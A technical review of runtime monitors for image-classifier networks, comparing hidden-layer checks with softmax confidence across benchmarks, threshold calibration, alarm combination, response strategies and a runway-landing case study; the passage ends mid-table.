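With the geometric mean, not knowing about the attack lowered G on the test images only slightly, from 0.791 to 0.787. Adding the wrong threats lowered it to 0.719. This case may be unusually favourable to familiar images, since Dang and colleagues note that FGSM leaves an image looking much like the original.

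The network's errors on familiar images seem to be a reasonable substitute for unknown failures. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) also used such errors to set a threshold for unfamiliar inputs, and found it stricter than the ideal one in every test. In the table, thresholds set from familiar images alone also tended to be stricter, producing more detections and more false alarms. The patent *Testing a neural network* suggests feeding the network manipulated images to set each layer's threshold. The 2024 results support this if the images resemble the attacks the system will face.

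All the false-alarm rates in the table are too high for a system that checks a constant stream of images. Researchers commonly set thresholds to accept 95% of correct answers. In Dang and colleagues' tests, the geometric mean gave a better balance than this convention but raised more false alarms. Engineers with a firm limit on false alarms should therefore set the threshold by quantile, and use examples of failures to estimate how many the monitor will catch.

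### A threshold for each class

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between classes. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Guarrera, Jin and colleagues applied one threshold to the maximum logit of a CIFAR-10 network, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% depending on the predicted class. For a traffic-sign network with 43 classes, it ranged from 0% to 24.1%.

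The overall false-alarm rate depends on which classes are common. If half the inputs belong to a class with a rate of 2.5% and half to a class with a rate of 8.8%, the overall rate is 5.7%. If the second class grows to 90% of inputs, the overall rate rises to 8.2%, although the network and the monitor haven't changed. Guarrera and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the system with images of a class that causes many false alarms.

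They solve this by taking a separate quantile for each predicted class, which brought the false-alarm rate for every CIFAR-10 class to between 5.0% and 5.1%. Rates this even suggest that they used the same images to set the thresholds and to measure the rates, because rates measured on 1,000 fresh images per class would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points. Separate thresholds usually raised the share of unfamiliar images missed only a little, if at all. With the maximum logit, that share rose from 39% to 42% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 57% to 65% for an ImageNet network, but fell slightly for two CIFAR-100 networks.

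Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes are a problem. If a class has only 50 calibration images, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a monitor with a 1% limit could never raise an alarm for that class. The monitor needs at least 99 images per class, and many more for a stable threshold. Engineers could group several rare classes under one threshold, but false-alarm rates would then vary more between classes.

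### Combining alarms from several layers

Checking more layers creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks four layers, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and raises the alarm if any layer looks abnormal. If the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Requiring all four layers to look abnormal would reduce the rate to one in 100 million, but the monitor would then miss any failure that looked normal in even one layer.

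Real layers aren't independent. If each of the four has a 1% false alarm rate, the combined rate can range from 1%, when all four give false alarms on the same inputs, to 4%, when no two layers do. Limiting each layer to 0.25% keeps the combined rate at or below 1% regardless of overlap. This can be stricter than necessary, so engineers may prefer to reduce the four results to one score, such as the smallest p-value, and calibrate that score on held-out data.

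Adding the layers' scores together is riskier. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which an unfamiliar input raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, leaving the sum unchanged. Their method sorts the p-values of K scores from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

iα / [K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

where α is the target false-alarm rate. For four layers and a target of 1%, the limits are 0.12%, 0.24%, 0.36% and 0.48%. One very suspicious layer can therefore raise the alarm, and so can four that are each moderately suspicious. The limits work for any dependence between layers. Magesh and colleagues tighten them further so that the guarantee covers most individual calibration sets. Even without this tightening, one layer can raise the alarm alone only if the calibration set has at least 833 inputs.

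Magesh and colleagues combined eleven scores from a CIFAR-10 network and tested them on four collections of unfamiliar images. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination detected between 97.0% and 98.0% of each collection, compared with between 82.8% and 91.0% for the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer. The calibration images came from the standard training set, so the network had probably trained on them, but the measured false-alarm rates still stayed within the guaranteed limit.

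### Rare errors and constant checking

A monitor's alarms become less trustworthy as the classifier improves. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of alarms that are justified is

precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

When Pinconschi and colleagues reran SelfChecker, it had a detection rate of about 64% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 answers from a weak classifier and a strong one.

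| | Classifier wrong 20% of the time | Classifier wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1,280 of 2,000 | 64 of 100 |
| False alarms | 240 of 8,000 | 297 of 9,900 |
| Alarms that are justified | 84% | 18% |

The strong classifier's monitor would regain a precision of 84% only if its false-alarm rate fell to about 0.12% with no loss of detection. Lower precision may still be acceptable if missed errors are serious enough. The monitor raises 297 false alarms to catch 64 errors, which is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

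A monitor that checks every video frame needs a very low false-alarm rate. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 1% means 1,080 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one an hour requires a rate of about 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor achieves this, engineers would need about 324,000 independent frames without a false alarm. That would be three hours of video if every frame were independent, but in practice they are not, so engineers would need much more.

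### Responses to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to suppress the output. This adds little delay beyond the monitor's running time, but it is safe only if the system can do without the output. According to the patent, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, mainly needs fewer missed objects, while emergency braking needs fewer false detections. Suppressing a false detection prevents needless braking, but if the detection was correct, the car can drive on as if the road were clear.

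A layer check may be especially likely to wrongly reject the detection of an unusual obstacle, such as an overturned lorry. One precaution is to reject only the label and keep the object as an unidentified obstacle, so that the car still avoids it.

A second check can remove many false alarms before the system acts. Suppose it confirms 80% of the strong classifier's justified alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 51 justified alarms and 15 false ones, which raises precision from 18% to 78%, but the system misses 13 more errors. The second check also takes time, and a car travelling at 45 mph covers two metres in 100 milliseconds. The patent mentions running the network again or requesting new input as other options. Running it again on the same image would normally give the same answer, though it could help after a temporary hardware fault.

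Requiring several suspicious frames in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent, because neighbouring frames are very similar. With independent frames, requiring three in a row would reduce 1,080 false alarms an hour to about one every nine hours. If each false alarm instead has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 1,080 suspicious frames form about 108 runs, and about 87 of those last at least three frames and still raise an alarm. Waiting for the third frame also adds 67 milliseconds, and the monitor will miss failures that appear in only one or two frames.

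Combining the p-values of many frames into one test can also cause too many false alarms, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With large samples and three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how dangerous it can be to delay the response to an alarm. An Uber test vehicle hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't correctly predict her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash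 Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It held back any planned braking for one second, during which the vehicle travelled about 18 metres. Action suppression didn't check the network's layers, but a monitor that did would create the same hazard if it held back a true detection while waiting for confirmation.

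Another response is to hand control to a simpler system, such as one that keeps the car in its lane and brings it to a stop. The simpler system has to be running and able to handle the current situation, and stopping in fast traffic has its own risks. The car in Tempe had factory-fitted systems designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, but they were inactive because they switched off whenever Uber's system was under test.

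Handing over to a person usually adds the longest delay, because the person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. Frequent false alarms would probably make people slower to respond. Uber's design relied on the operator to take control once the system could no longer avoid the collision. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

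## How layer checks compare with final confidence in tests

A network's final confidence is a fixed function of the activations in its last hidden layer. Any check on the confidence, such as rejecting an output when its confidence is below 0.9, is therefore also a check on that layer. The best possible check on the last hidden layer can't do worse than the best final-confidence check, and it may do better.

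Henzinger and colleagues similarly point out that a softmax threshold of 0.9 is equivalent to monitoring the output layer with one of their boxes per class. Each box spans 0.9 to 1 for the probability of its own class and places no limits on the probabilities of the other classes.

### Why more information may not help

The same argument favours earlier layers over later ones, and the raw image over every layer, because the network computes each layer from the one before. An ideal monitor of the pixels would do at least as well as any layer check, but nobody knows how to build one. Engineers have to build real monitors from a limited number of examples, usually without knowing in advance which activations matter.

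Suppose a last hidden layer has 512 independent activations, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One activation averages 2 higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and the rest don't differ. A monitor that uses only that activation has an AUROC of 0.92. Another monitor adds up the squared distances of all 512 activations from their right-answer averages. Its total averages 512 for right answers and 516 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 32, so its AUROC is only about 0.54 even though it includes the useful activation.

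The final confidence score often resembles the single-activation monitor. Training sets the output layer's weights using every labelled example, so the score emphasises activations that separate the classes. Those activations are often relevant to errors on familiar inputs, because an image that falls between two classes is easy to misclassify. They may be less useful for recognising an image that belongs to none of the classes, so a layer check is more likely to help with unfamiliar inputs than with familiar ones.

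### New classes in small networks

Henzinger and colleagues' tests with boxes support this expectation, at least for small networks. They used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. For each collection, they trained networks on the first two classes, the first three and so on, then tested every network on images from all the classes. In a ten-class collection, 80% of the test images were unfamiliar to a network trained on two classes, and 10% were unfamiliar to one trained on nine.

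One test compared the boxes with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. A network with two classes always gives one of them a probability of at least 0.5, so the test also included thresholds adjusted for the number of classes, which raised 0.9 to 0.95 for two classes. The softmax check still performed poorly when the network had been trained on few classes, while the boxes detected many of the inputs from new classes.

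Henzinger and colleagues show the detection results only as bar charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They also tested softmax at only two fixed thresholds, which gives little information about how well it ranks the images. A threshold of 0.999 might have caught many more images from new classes, perhaps with no more false alarms than the boxes produced.

They also tried combining the two checks, for instance by applying the softmax threshold to every input that the boxes accepted, but found no combination better than the boxes alone. They suggest this may be because the softmax threshold is a special case of their method. That explanation is incomplete, because the boxes they built from training activations were not the special boxes that reproduce a softmax threshold, so the two checks could still disagree. A simpler possibility is that the extra detections came with too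 many extra false alarms, since requiring inputs to pass a second check can only add alarms.

### Near and far unfamiliar images

Layer checks look weaker in larger tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar images. It divided the images into "near" collections, which are hard to tell from the training data, and "far" ones, which are easier. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near images show other kinds of object, and the far images include digits, textures and scenes.

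The table gives the average AUROC for six methods that leave the network unchanged. The networks are ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, and ResNet-50 for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Softmax and energy use only the final scores.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.906 | 0.871 | 0.753 |
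| CIFAR-10, far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.904 | 0.785 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.619 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.747 | 0.932 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.554 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.743 | 0.902 | 0.937 | 0.957 |

ReAct and ASH combine a layer check with a final score. ReAct caps the largest activations in the last hidden layer, while ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest. The monitor then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations and computes an energy score from the output.

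On near images, the layer checks improved little or not at all on softmax. The best one in the table beat softmax by 0.026 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.022 on the full ImageNet. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, no layer check that left the network unchanged beat softmax. Temperature scaling, which uses only the final scores, did slightly better than softmax, at 0.837.

Layer checks helped more with far images. On the full ImageNet, ASH beat softmax by 0.105. But the energy score, which doesn't use the hidden layers, beat softmax by 0.042, so about two-fifths of ASH's gain came from choosing a better final score. An engineer who compares a new layer check only with softmax may wrongly attribute that part of the gain to the hidden layers.

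The best method also varied between networks. ASH was the strongest of the six on the full ImageNet but by far the weakest on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers, and both ASH and ReAct did much worse on them than on ResNet-50. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that also accounts for an image's distance from the training data as a whole worked much better on the transformers.

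A version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers had a lower AUROC than the single-layer version in every comparison. On near images for the full ImageNet, it scored 0.497, no better than chance. One would expect this from the 512-activation example if most of the added values are noise.

Some of the gains also require much more computation. Zhang and colleagues found that nearest neighbours and ASH were among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer than softmax. ReAct added very little time, which makes it more practical for a network like ResNet-50.

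The division into near and far is partly circular for ImageNet. Its thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues couldn't easily sort the unfamiliar collections by meaning, so they sorted them by how well the detectors performed on them. Lower scores on near images are therefore expected, and the differences between methods within each group are more informative.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

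A monitor can be very good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor at detecting wrong answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a CIFAR-10 network that classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. The network was still right on 80.4% of the images at a brightness factor of 2 and 55.2% at a factor of 3.

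Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 original images and 10,000 copies at a brightness factor of 3. The network gets 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the copies wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject every copy and accept every original, catching 88% of the errors but also rejecting 5,520 correct answers. At a factor of 2, it would catch only 76% of the errors and reject 8,040 correct answers. It is also unclear whether images at this milder setting should count as unfamiliar.

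Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 tests, using two networks for each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets included new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. Even for new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median test, because it accepted every mistake on familiar images. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

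They then compared six real monitors. Two read the last hidden layer, using boxes or the Mahalanobis distance. The other four used softmax or energy, each with and without ReAct. The monitors ranked differently for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for detecting wrong answers. The boxes clearly had the highest detection rate for wrong answers but not for unfamiliar inputs, and ReAct's benefits were also clearest for wrong answers.

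On average, the boxes caught 75% of errors, and 68% of their alarms were justified. Their high detection rate doesn't make them the best monitor, because a monitor can catch more errors simply by raising more alarms. Leaving misclassified training images out of the reference raised the detection rate to 77% and barely changed the share of justified alarms. For the pairwise comparisons, Guérin and colleagues report p-values, which indicate whether a difference is likely to be real but don't measure its size.

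Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem by adding corrupted images, images in different styles and newly collected photographs to the familiar ImageNet images. The added images still showed known classes, so a monitor should accept them. For most methods, the AUROC on unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes fell by more than 0.10. It fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for softmax and from 0.738 to 0.612 for SHE, which compares the last hidden layer with a stored pattern for each class.

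This test penalises monitors for some sensible alarms. The network was right on only 54% of the enlarged set of familiar images, so nearly half of the answers that a monitor was supposed to accept were wrong. For example, a monitor would score lower for rejecting a blurred image of a dog that the network had misclassified as a cat.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a reasonable goal in some systems, because a correct answer in untested conditions gives engineers little basis for relying on the next one. But if the purpose is to stop wrong outputs, the test should measure how well the check detects them. The two goals coincide only for inputs from classes the network was not trained to recognize, because it has no correct answer to give.

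### Softmax as a detector of errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, directly tested how well monitors detect wrong answers. They used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Their tests also covered corrupted images, entirely new classes, and new varieties of known classes, such as a tree species missing from the training data.

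The main measure in these tests is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. The monitor ranks the answers from most to least trusted. The evaluator then calculates the error rate among accepted answers at every possible threshold and averages these rates, so a lower AURC is better. Suppose four ranked answers are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong answer were ranked last, the average would be 0.063.

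Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the network makes fewer mistakes. This matters for methods that change the network, because a change that adds many easily detected errors could raise AUROC while making the whole system less reliable.

The table gives results for a transformer on tests based on CIFAR-100, in thousandths.

| Test images | Softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
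| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Softmax was better than the Mahalanobis distance in all twelve tests on images from known classes, across the six collections. On new classes, the Mahalanobis distance was usually better, although softmax was better on house numbers and wildlife photographs. The differences on new classes are also larger than they look, because a monitor can't reduce the AURC to zero. When half the answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.153.

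The maximum logit, which doesn't use hidden layers, shows the same split. It was worse than softmax at finding errors on known classes but slightly better at detecting inputs from new classes. The choice among final scores therefore depends on the kind of failure, as does the choice between final scores and layer checks.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they took from the literature beats softmax across a realistic range of failures. In their results, the best or close to best method on everything except new classes was either plain softmax or an average over 50 runs of the network with some neurons randomly switched off. Averaging improved results on all six ordinary test sets for the convolution networks, but it takes far more computation than a single run. It also did much worse than a single run for the transformer on tissue samples from a new source, where it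 raised AURC from 62.5 to 304 thousandths.

The conclusion covers few layer checks. Jaeger and colleagues mainly tested the Mahalanobis distance and ConfidNet, one of SelfChecker's rivals, but not boxes, nearest neighbours or votes among layers. ConfidNet beat plain softmax on three of the six ordinary test sets. It cut AURC from 10.1 to 5.0 thousandths on tissue samples but raised it from 62 to 143 on wildlife photographs.

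Rounding can also make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent values extremely close to 1. Once the top class's score leads the others by more than about 17 points, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. Leads of 18 and 30 then give the same confidence, so the monitor can't rank them.

This happened to 82% of the transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.86 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.89 to 0.94 on a collection based on ImageNet. The convolutional networks hardly benefited, probably because their top scores had smaller leads. A layer check could therefore appear clearly better than the 32-bit confidence score when the only problem was the softmax calculation.

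### SelfChecker's missing comparison

SelfChecker, which takes a vote among hidden layers, is the layer check most likely to beat softmax confidence on familiar inputs. On average it beat the three other methods it was tested against, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare it with softmax. They report that 63% of VGG-16's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had a softmax confidence above 0.8, so rejecting every answer at or below 0.8 would catch 37% of the errors. SelfChecker caught 49%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. A softmax threshold would have to be higher than 0.8 to catch as many, and they don't report how many correct answers such a threshold would reject.

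In Jaeger and colleagues' results, the softmax confidence of a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.937 for finding errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to catching roughly 46% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. The difference from SelfChecker's 49% is too small to mean much, because the networks were not the same and real scores need not follow bell curves.

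SelfChecker looks much stronger on CIFAR-100. It caught 84.2% of VGG-16's errors with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. A single setting with detection rate D and false-alarm rate F implies an AUROC of at least

(1 + D − F) / 2

provided the monitor performs no worse than random choices between that setting and the two extremes of accepting or rejecting everything. This gives 0.888, compared with 0.873 for softmax in Jaeger and colleagues' study. The comparison again involves different networks, which were 67% and 73% accurate. The 2024 replication of SelfChecker covered only a small CIFAR-10 network, so it can't confirm this result.

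Xiao and colleagues take SelfChecker's advantage over ConfidNet as evidence that internal layers matter, because ConfidNet uses only high-level features. But they also say ConfidNet had few wrong answers to learn from and overfitted its training data, so its weaker performance may have more to do with its training examples than with the layers it uses. Comparing SelfChecker with softmax on the same answers, at the same false-alarm rate, would be much more informative.

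### The ratings in the 2025 survey

In their survey of November 2025, Schotschneider and colleagues rate each type of monitor with ticks, giving more ticks for better coverage.

| What the monitor reads | Errors on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden layers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ratings are based on sixteen published methods, not on a common test, and Schotschneider and colleagues give no rule for converting results into ticks. The methods also monitor networks that do different tasks, from recognising digits to estimating depth, so their results are not directly comparable.

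The rating for attacks has particularly little support in the survey's list of methods. Four of the listed methods address attacks, and none of them primarily monitors hidden activations. One uses softmax outputs, another measures how much an input can change before the answer changes, and a third compares edges in the image with edges in the outputs. The fourth combines several signals, including confidence and maps of the image regions that influenced the answer.

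The two ticks for errors on familiar inputs also rest on narrow evidence. The survey lists only one hidden-layer monitor under errors, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor for missed objects, and puts the rest under unfamiliar inputs or hardware faults. Cheng and colleagues' monitor arguably belongs under errors too. Neither monitor's results show that hidden layers are better than final confidence for a classifier, and Jaeger and colleagues' tests suggest the opposite. The three ticks for unfamiliar inputs fit the OpenOOD v1.5 results for far images but overstate the case for hidden-layer checks on near ones.

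### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from differences in the networks used. In Henzinger and colleagues' tests, the advantage of layer checks over softmax shrank as the number of classes the network was trained on grew. This may be because the softmax output for two classes depends only on the gap between two scores, while the last hidden layer may have 40 or 84 activations. With a thousand classes, an unfamiliar image is more likely to resemble several classes at once, which lowers the top probability.

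The same method can also perform differently on different types of network. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554 on near images for ResNet-50, but Jaeger and colleagues found it useful for new classes when the network was a transformer. One reason may be the differences in activation size that Müller and Hein identified in 2025.

Weak baselines explain another part of the disagreement. A layer check can more easily beat a softmax threshold of 0.9 than an energy score or a well-chosen threshold. A fair test would compare layer checks with softmax, the maximum logit and energy, all calculated with enough precision, at the same false-alarm rate.

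Researchers can also make a method look better by tuning it on the failures they later use to test it. Zhang and colleagues note that several earlier studies, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis method, chose settings using test images. For their comparison, they chose settings using separate unfamiliar images, from classes that didn't appear in the test. They also left out older collections with visible processing artefacts, which a monitor could detect without recognising anything unfamiliar in the picture.

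Tuning can also favour final confidence. For every monitor except the boxes, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 score on the test data. Their version of the boxes has no adjustable threshold, so it could not benefit. Softmax, energy and the Mahalanobis distance would probably do somewhat worse against unforeseen failures than in these tests.

Results from 2025 and 2026 don't show that any layer check is reliably better than final confidence for every kind of failure. On unfamiliar images, Guglielmo and Masana's gains depended on using the test results to choose the layer, and Meza De la Jara and colleagues saw gains mostly with CLIP. On familiar inputs, Shin and Kim's hidden-layer signal added less as the softmax check improved.

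Improving the network may also help more than improving the monitor. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a large image model trained on unlabelled pictures. It was more accurate than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design, and consistently better at detecting unfamiliar images using only softmax or the maximum logit. Better training also made some layer checks more useful. When the team trained ResNet-50 on artificially varied images, using a method called AugMix, softmax improved from 0.760 to 0.775 on near images and ASH improved from 0.782 to 0.822.

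### The better-supported check for each failure

The table covers monitors that leave the network unchanged. Its entries for manipulated inputs apply to attackers who don't know about the monitor. The entries for memory faults and missed objects come from studies that tested layer checks without comparing them directly with final confidence.

| Kind of failure | Better-supported check | Strength of evidence |
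|---|---|---|
| Far unfamiliar inputs | Layer check chosen for the network | Fairly strong, but the best method varies |
| Near unfamiliar inputs | No clear winner | Fairly strong evidence that any gain is small |
| Errors on familiar inputs | Softmax confidence | Fairly strong against the Mahalanobis distance, weak against votes among layers |
| Errors on corrupted images or new varieties of known classes | Softmax confidence | Moderate, from one large study with few layer checks |
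| Manipulated inputs | Layer check | Weak, with few separate comparisons |
| Memory faults | Layer check | Good detection results, but no direct comparison |
| Missed objects | Layer check | Moderate detection results, but no direct comparison |

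## Where the check fails and how to judge it fit for use

A layer check that suits the failure it targets can still stop working after installation because of the data used to build its reference, a change in the surroundings or an update to the network. Engineers can recognise most of these problems by their patterns if they log the alarms and regularly label a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs.

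### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar input produces normal activations | Wrong answers with low suspicion scores appear in labelled samples or incident reports | Watch another layer, or add a check that doesn't read the network |
| The training data are thin | False alarms concentrate in rare classes and conditions | Add data for those cases, or widen the reference |
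| The camera or weather changes harmlessly | Alarms rise for most classes at once, while accuracy stays the same | Recalibrate on acceptable inputs from the new conditions |
| Retraining or compression makes the reference obsolete | Scores change on inputs that the monitor has checked before | Rebuild the reference and repeat the tests |

The monitor accepts an unfamiliar input if its activations are normal, so the failure goes unnoticed at the time. A stricter threshold rarely helps, because the input scores about the same as a familiar one. The monitor also misses cases where the right answer changes but the input doesn't. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept drift. For example, if a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning, the sign would produce the same activations as before, but the network's answer would now be wrong.

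Engineers can test whether too little training data is causing false alarms by building the reference from half the data, then from all of it, and comparing the false-alarm rates. If the neurons are independent, doubling the data roughly halves a box monitor's false-alarm rate. For the traffic-sign monitor with 84 neurons, going from 900 to 1,800 images per class would cut the expected rate from about 17% to 9%. If the rate hardly falls, the inputs in use probably differ systematically from the training data, and more of the same data won't help.

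A new camera with warmer colours can shift many activations without causing any errors, but engineers have to confirm that the change is harmless before they silence the alarms. Naveed and colleagues note that correct labels are often unavailable in use, so teams treat a shift in the data as a sign of falling accuracy, which is misleading when the change is harmless. Labelling a sample of the new images gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 400 images and an accuracy of 92%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. Adding the new images to the reference stops the alarms but also makes the check more likely to miss real failures. Separate references for day and night stay tighter, but the system has to know which one applies.

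Retraining can make a reference useless even if the network's answers stay the same. Suppose an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The outputs don't change, but the monitor now compares each neuron with the other's range. Retraining from a new random start can rearrange a whole layer in this way. Compression by rounding usually changes less, as Duan found with language-model probes, but it can turn an activation of 0.02 into 0, which alters an on-off pattern. Engineers can store an identifier for the exact network with each reference and block any mismatched pair from running.

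Detection results on ordinary manipulated inputs do not carry over to inputs that an attacker manipulates with the monitor in mind.

### What the monitor shares with the network

A layer check relies on the features learned by the network it is checking, so it can miss errors caused by a missing feature. Suppose a network learned to recognise pedestrians from photographs of people standing or walking, and never learned a feature for someone lying on the road. The network misses that person, and its hidden layers may contain nothing unusual for the monitor to detect. Schotschneider and colleagues point out more generally that the features a network extracts depend on its training data.

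Engineers can multiply a network's error rate by its monitor's miss rate only if tests show that the network and the monitor fail independently. If a network is wrong on 1% of inputs and an independent monitor misses 10% of those errors, 0.1% of inputs lead to an undetected error. But suppose half the errors come from features the network never learned, and the monitor misses all of these and 10% of the rest. The undetected share is then 0.5% plus 0.05%, or 0.55% of inputs.

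| Check | What it shares with the network | What it may still catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer check | Camera, training data and learned features | Unusual activations, memory faults | Access to the network's internals |
| Separately trained model | Camera, and often the training data and labels | Errors peculiar to one network | Running a second model |
| Second sensor | Some weather effects, and perhaps the labels | Objects that the camera or its network misses | Hardware, alignment and conflicting readings |

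A separately trained model is not fully independent of the model it checks if both learned from the same photographs. If none of those photographs shows a person lying down, neither model has an example to learn from. A lidar can still return an echo from that person, and a simple rule that detects solid obstacles doesn't need to classify them. However, heavy fog can degrade the lidar and the camera together.

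Conventional safety monitors often rely on a second source of observation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that this is difficult for computer vision, because there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Their study of aircraft landing includes one check that uses position data instead of the image, which gives some idea of how much an independent source helps.

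### The vision-based landing study

Dario and colleagues, who include engineers at the aerospace company Thales, sort monitors into three types:

- Operating-condition monitors check whether the system is being used where its designers intended, a range called the operational design domain.
- Unfamiliar-input monitors compare the input with the training data, without reading the network.
- Model-scope monitors look for signs that the network itself has gone wrong, in its hidden layers or its output.

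Layer checks and final-confidence checks are both model-scope monitors, including those that researchers usually call out-of-distribution detectors. Dario and colleagues argue that strange activations can come from a strange input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and that the monitor can't distinguish between these causes. They therefore want engineers to score all such monitors on how well they detect wrong answers.

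The experiment used YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, trained to find the runway in synthetic images from LARD, a public landing dataset. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images were within the planned range of positions and angles, so the rest were discarded. All images of the same runway were kept in one set because they are very similar. The detector was trained on images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others.

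One monitor of each type then checked the images in sequence. The operating-condition monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The layer check applied clustered boxes, built only from correct detections, to the last layer before the output.

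An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately (an overlap of less than 0.7). By this standard, 20.2% of images were errors. For the layer check, Dario and colleagues report a safety gain (errors rejected) of 4.0%, a residual hazard (errors accepted) of 16.2% and an availability cost (correct answers rejected) of 6.6%, each as a share of all images. These shares convert to the following rates.

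| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Layer check | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Random alarms would be justified 20% of the time, so only the layer check was clearly better than chance at finding errors. The position data are independent of the network, but independence helps only if the second source is informative about the error, and these data carry little information about whether the network has found the runway.

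Together, the three monitors caught 48% of errors, slightly less than the 51% or so that three unrelated monitors with the same detection rates would catch. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This shows only that the monitors overlap little, which would also be true of random alarms. The detector's reported recall is also slightly inconsistent with the error count. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and every image shows exactly one, so at least 21.9% of images should count as errors.

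A second experiment used test images altered in five ways. The table shows the layer check's results at the strongest level of each alteration.

| Change to the image | Detector wrong | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20% | 8% |
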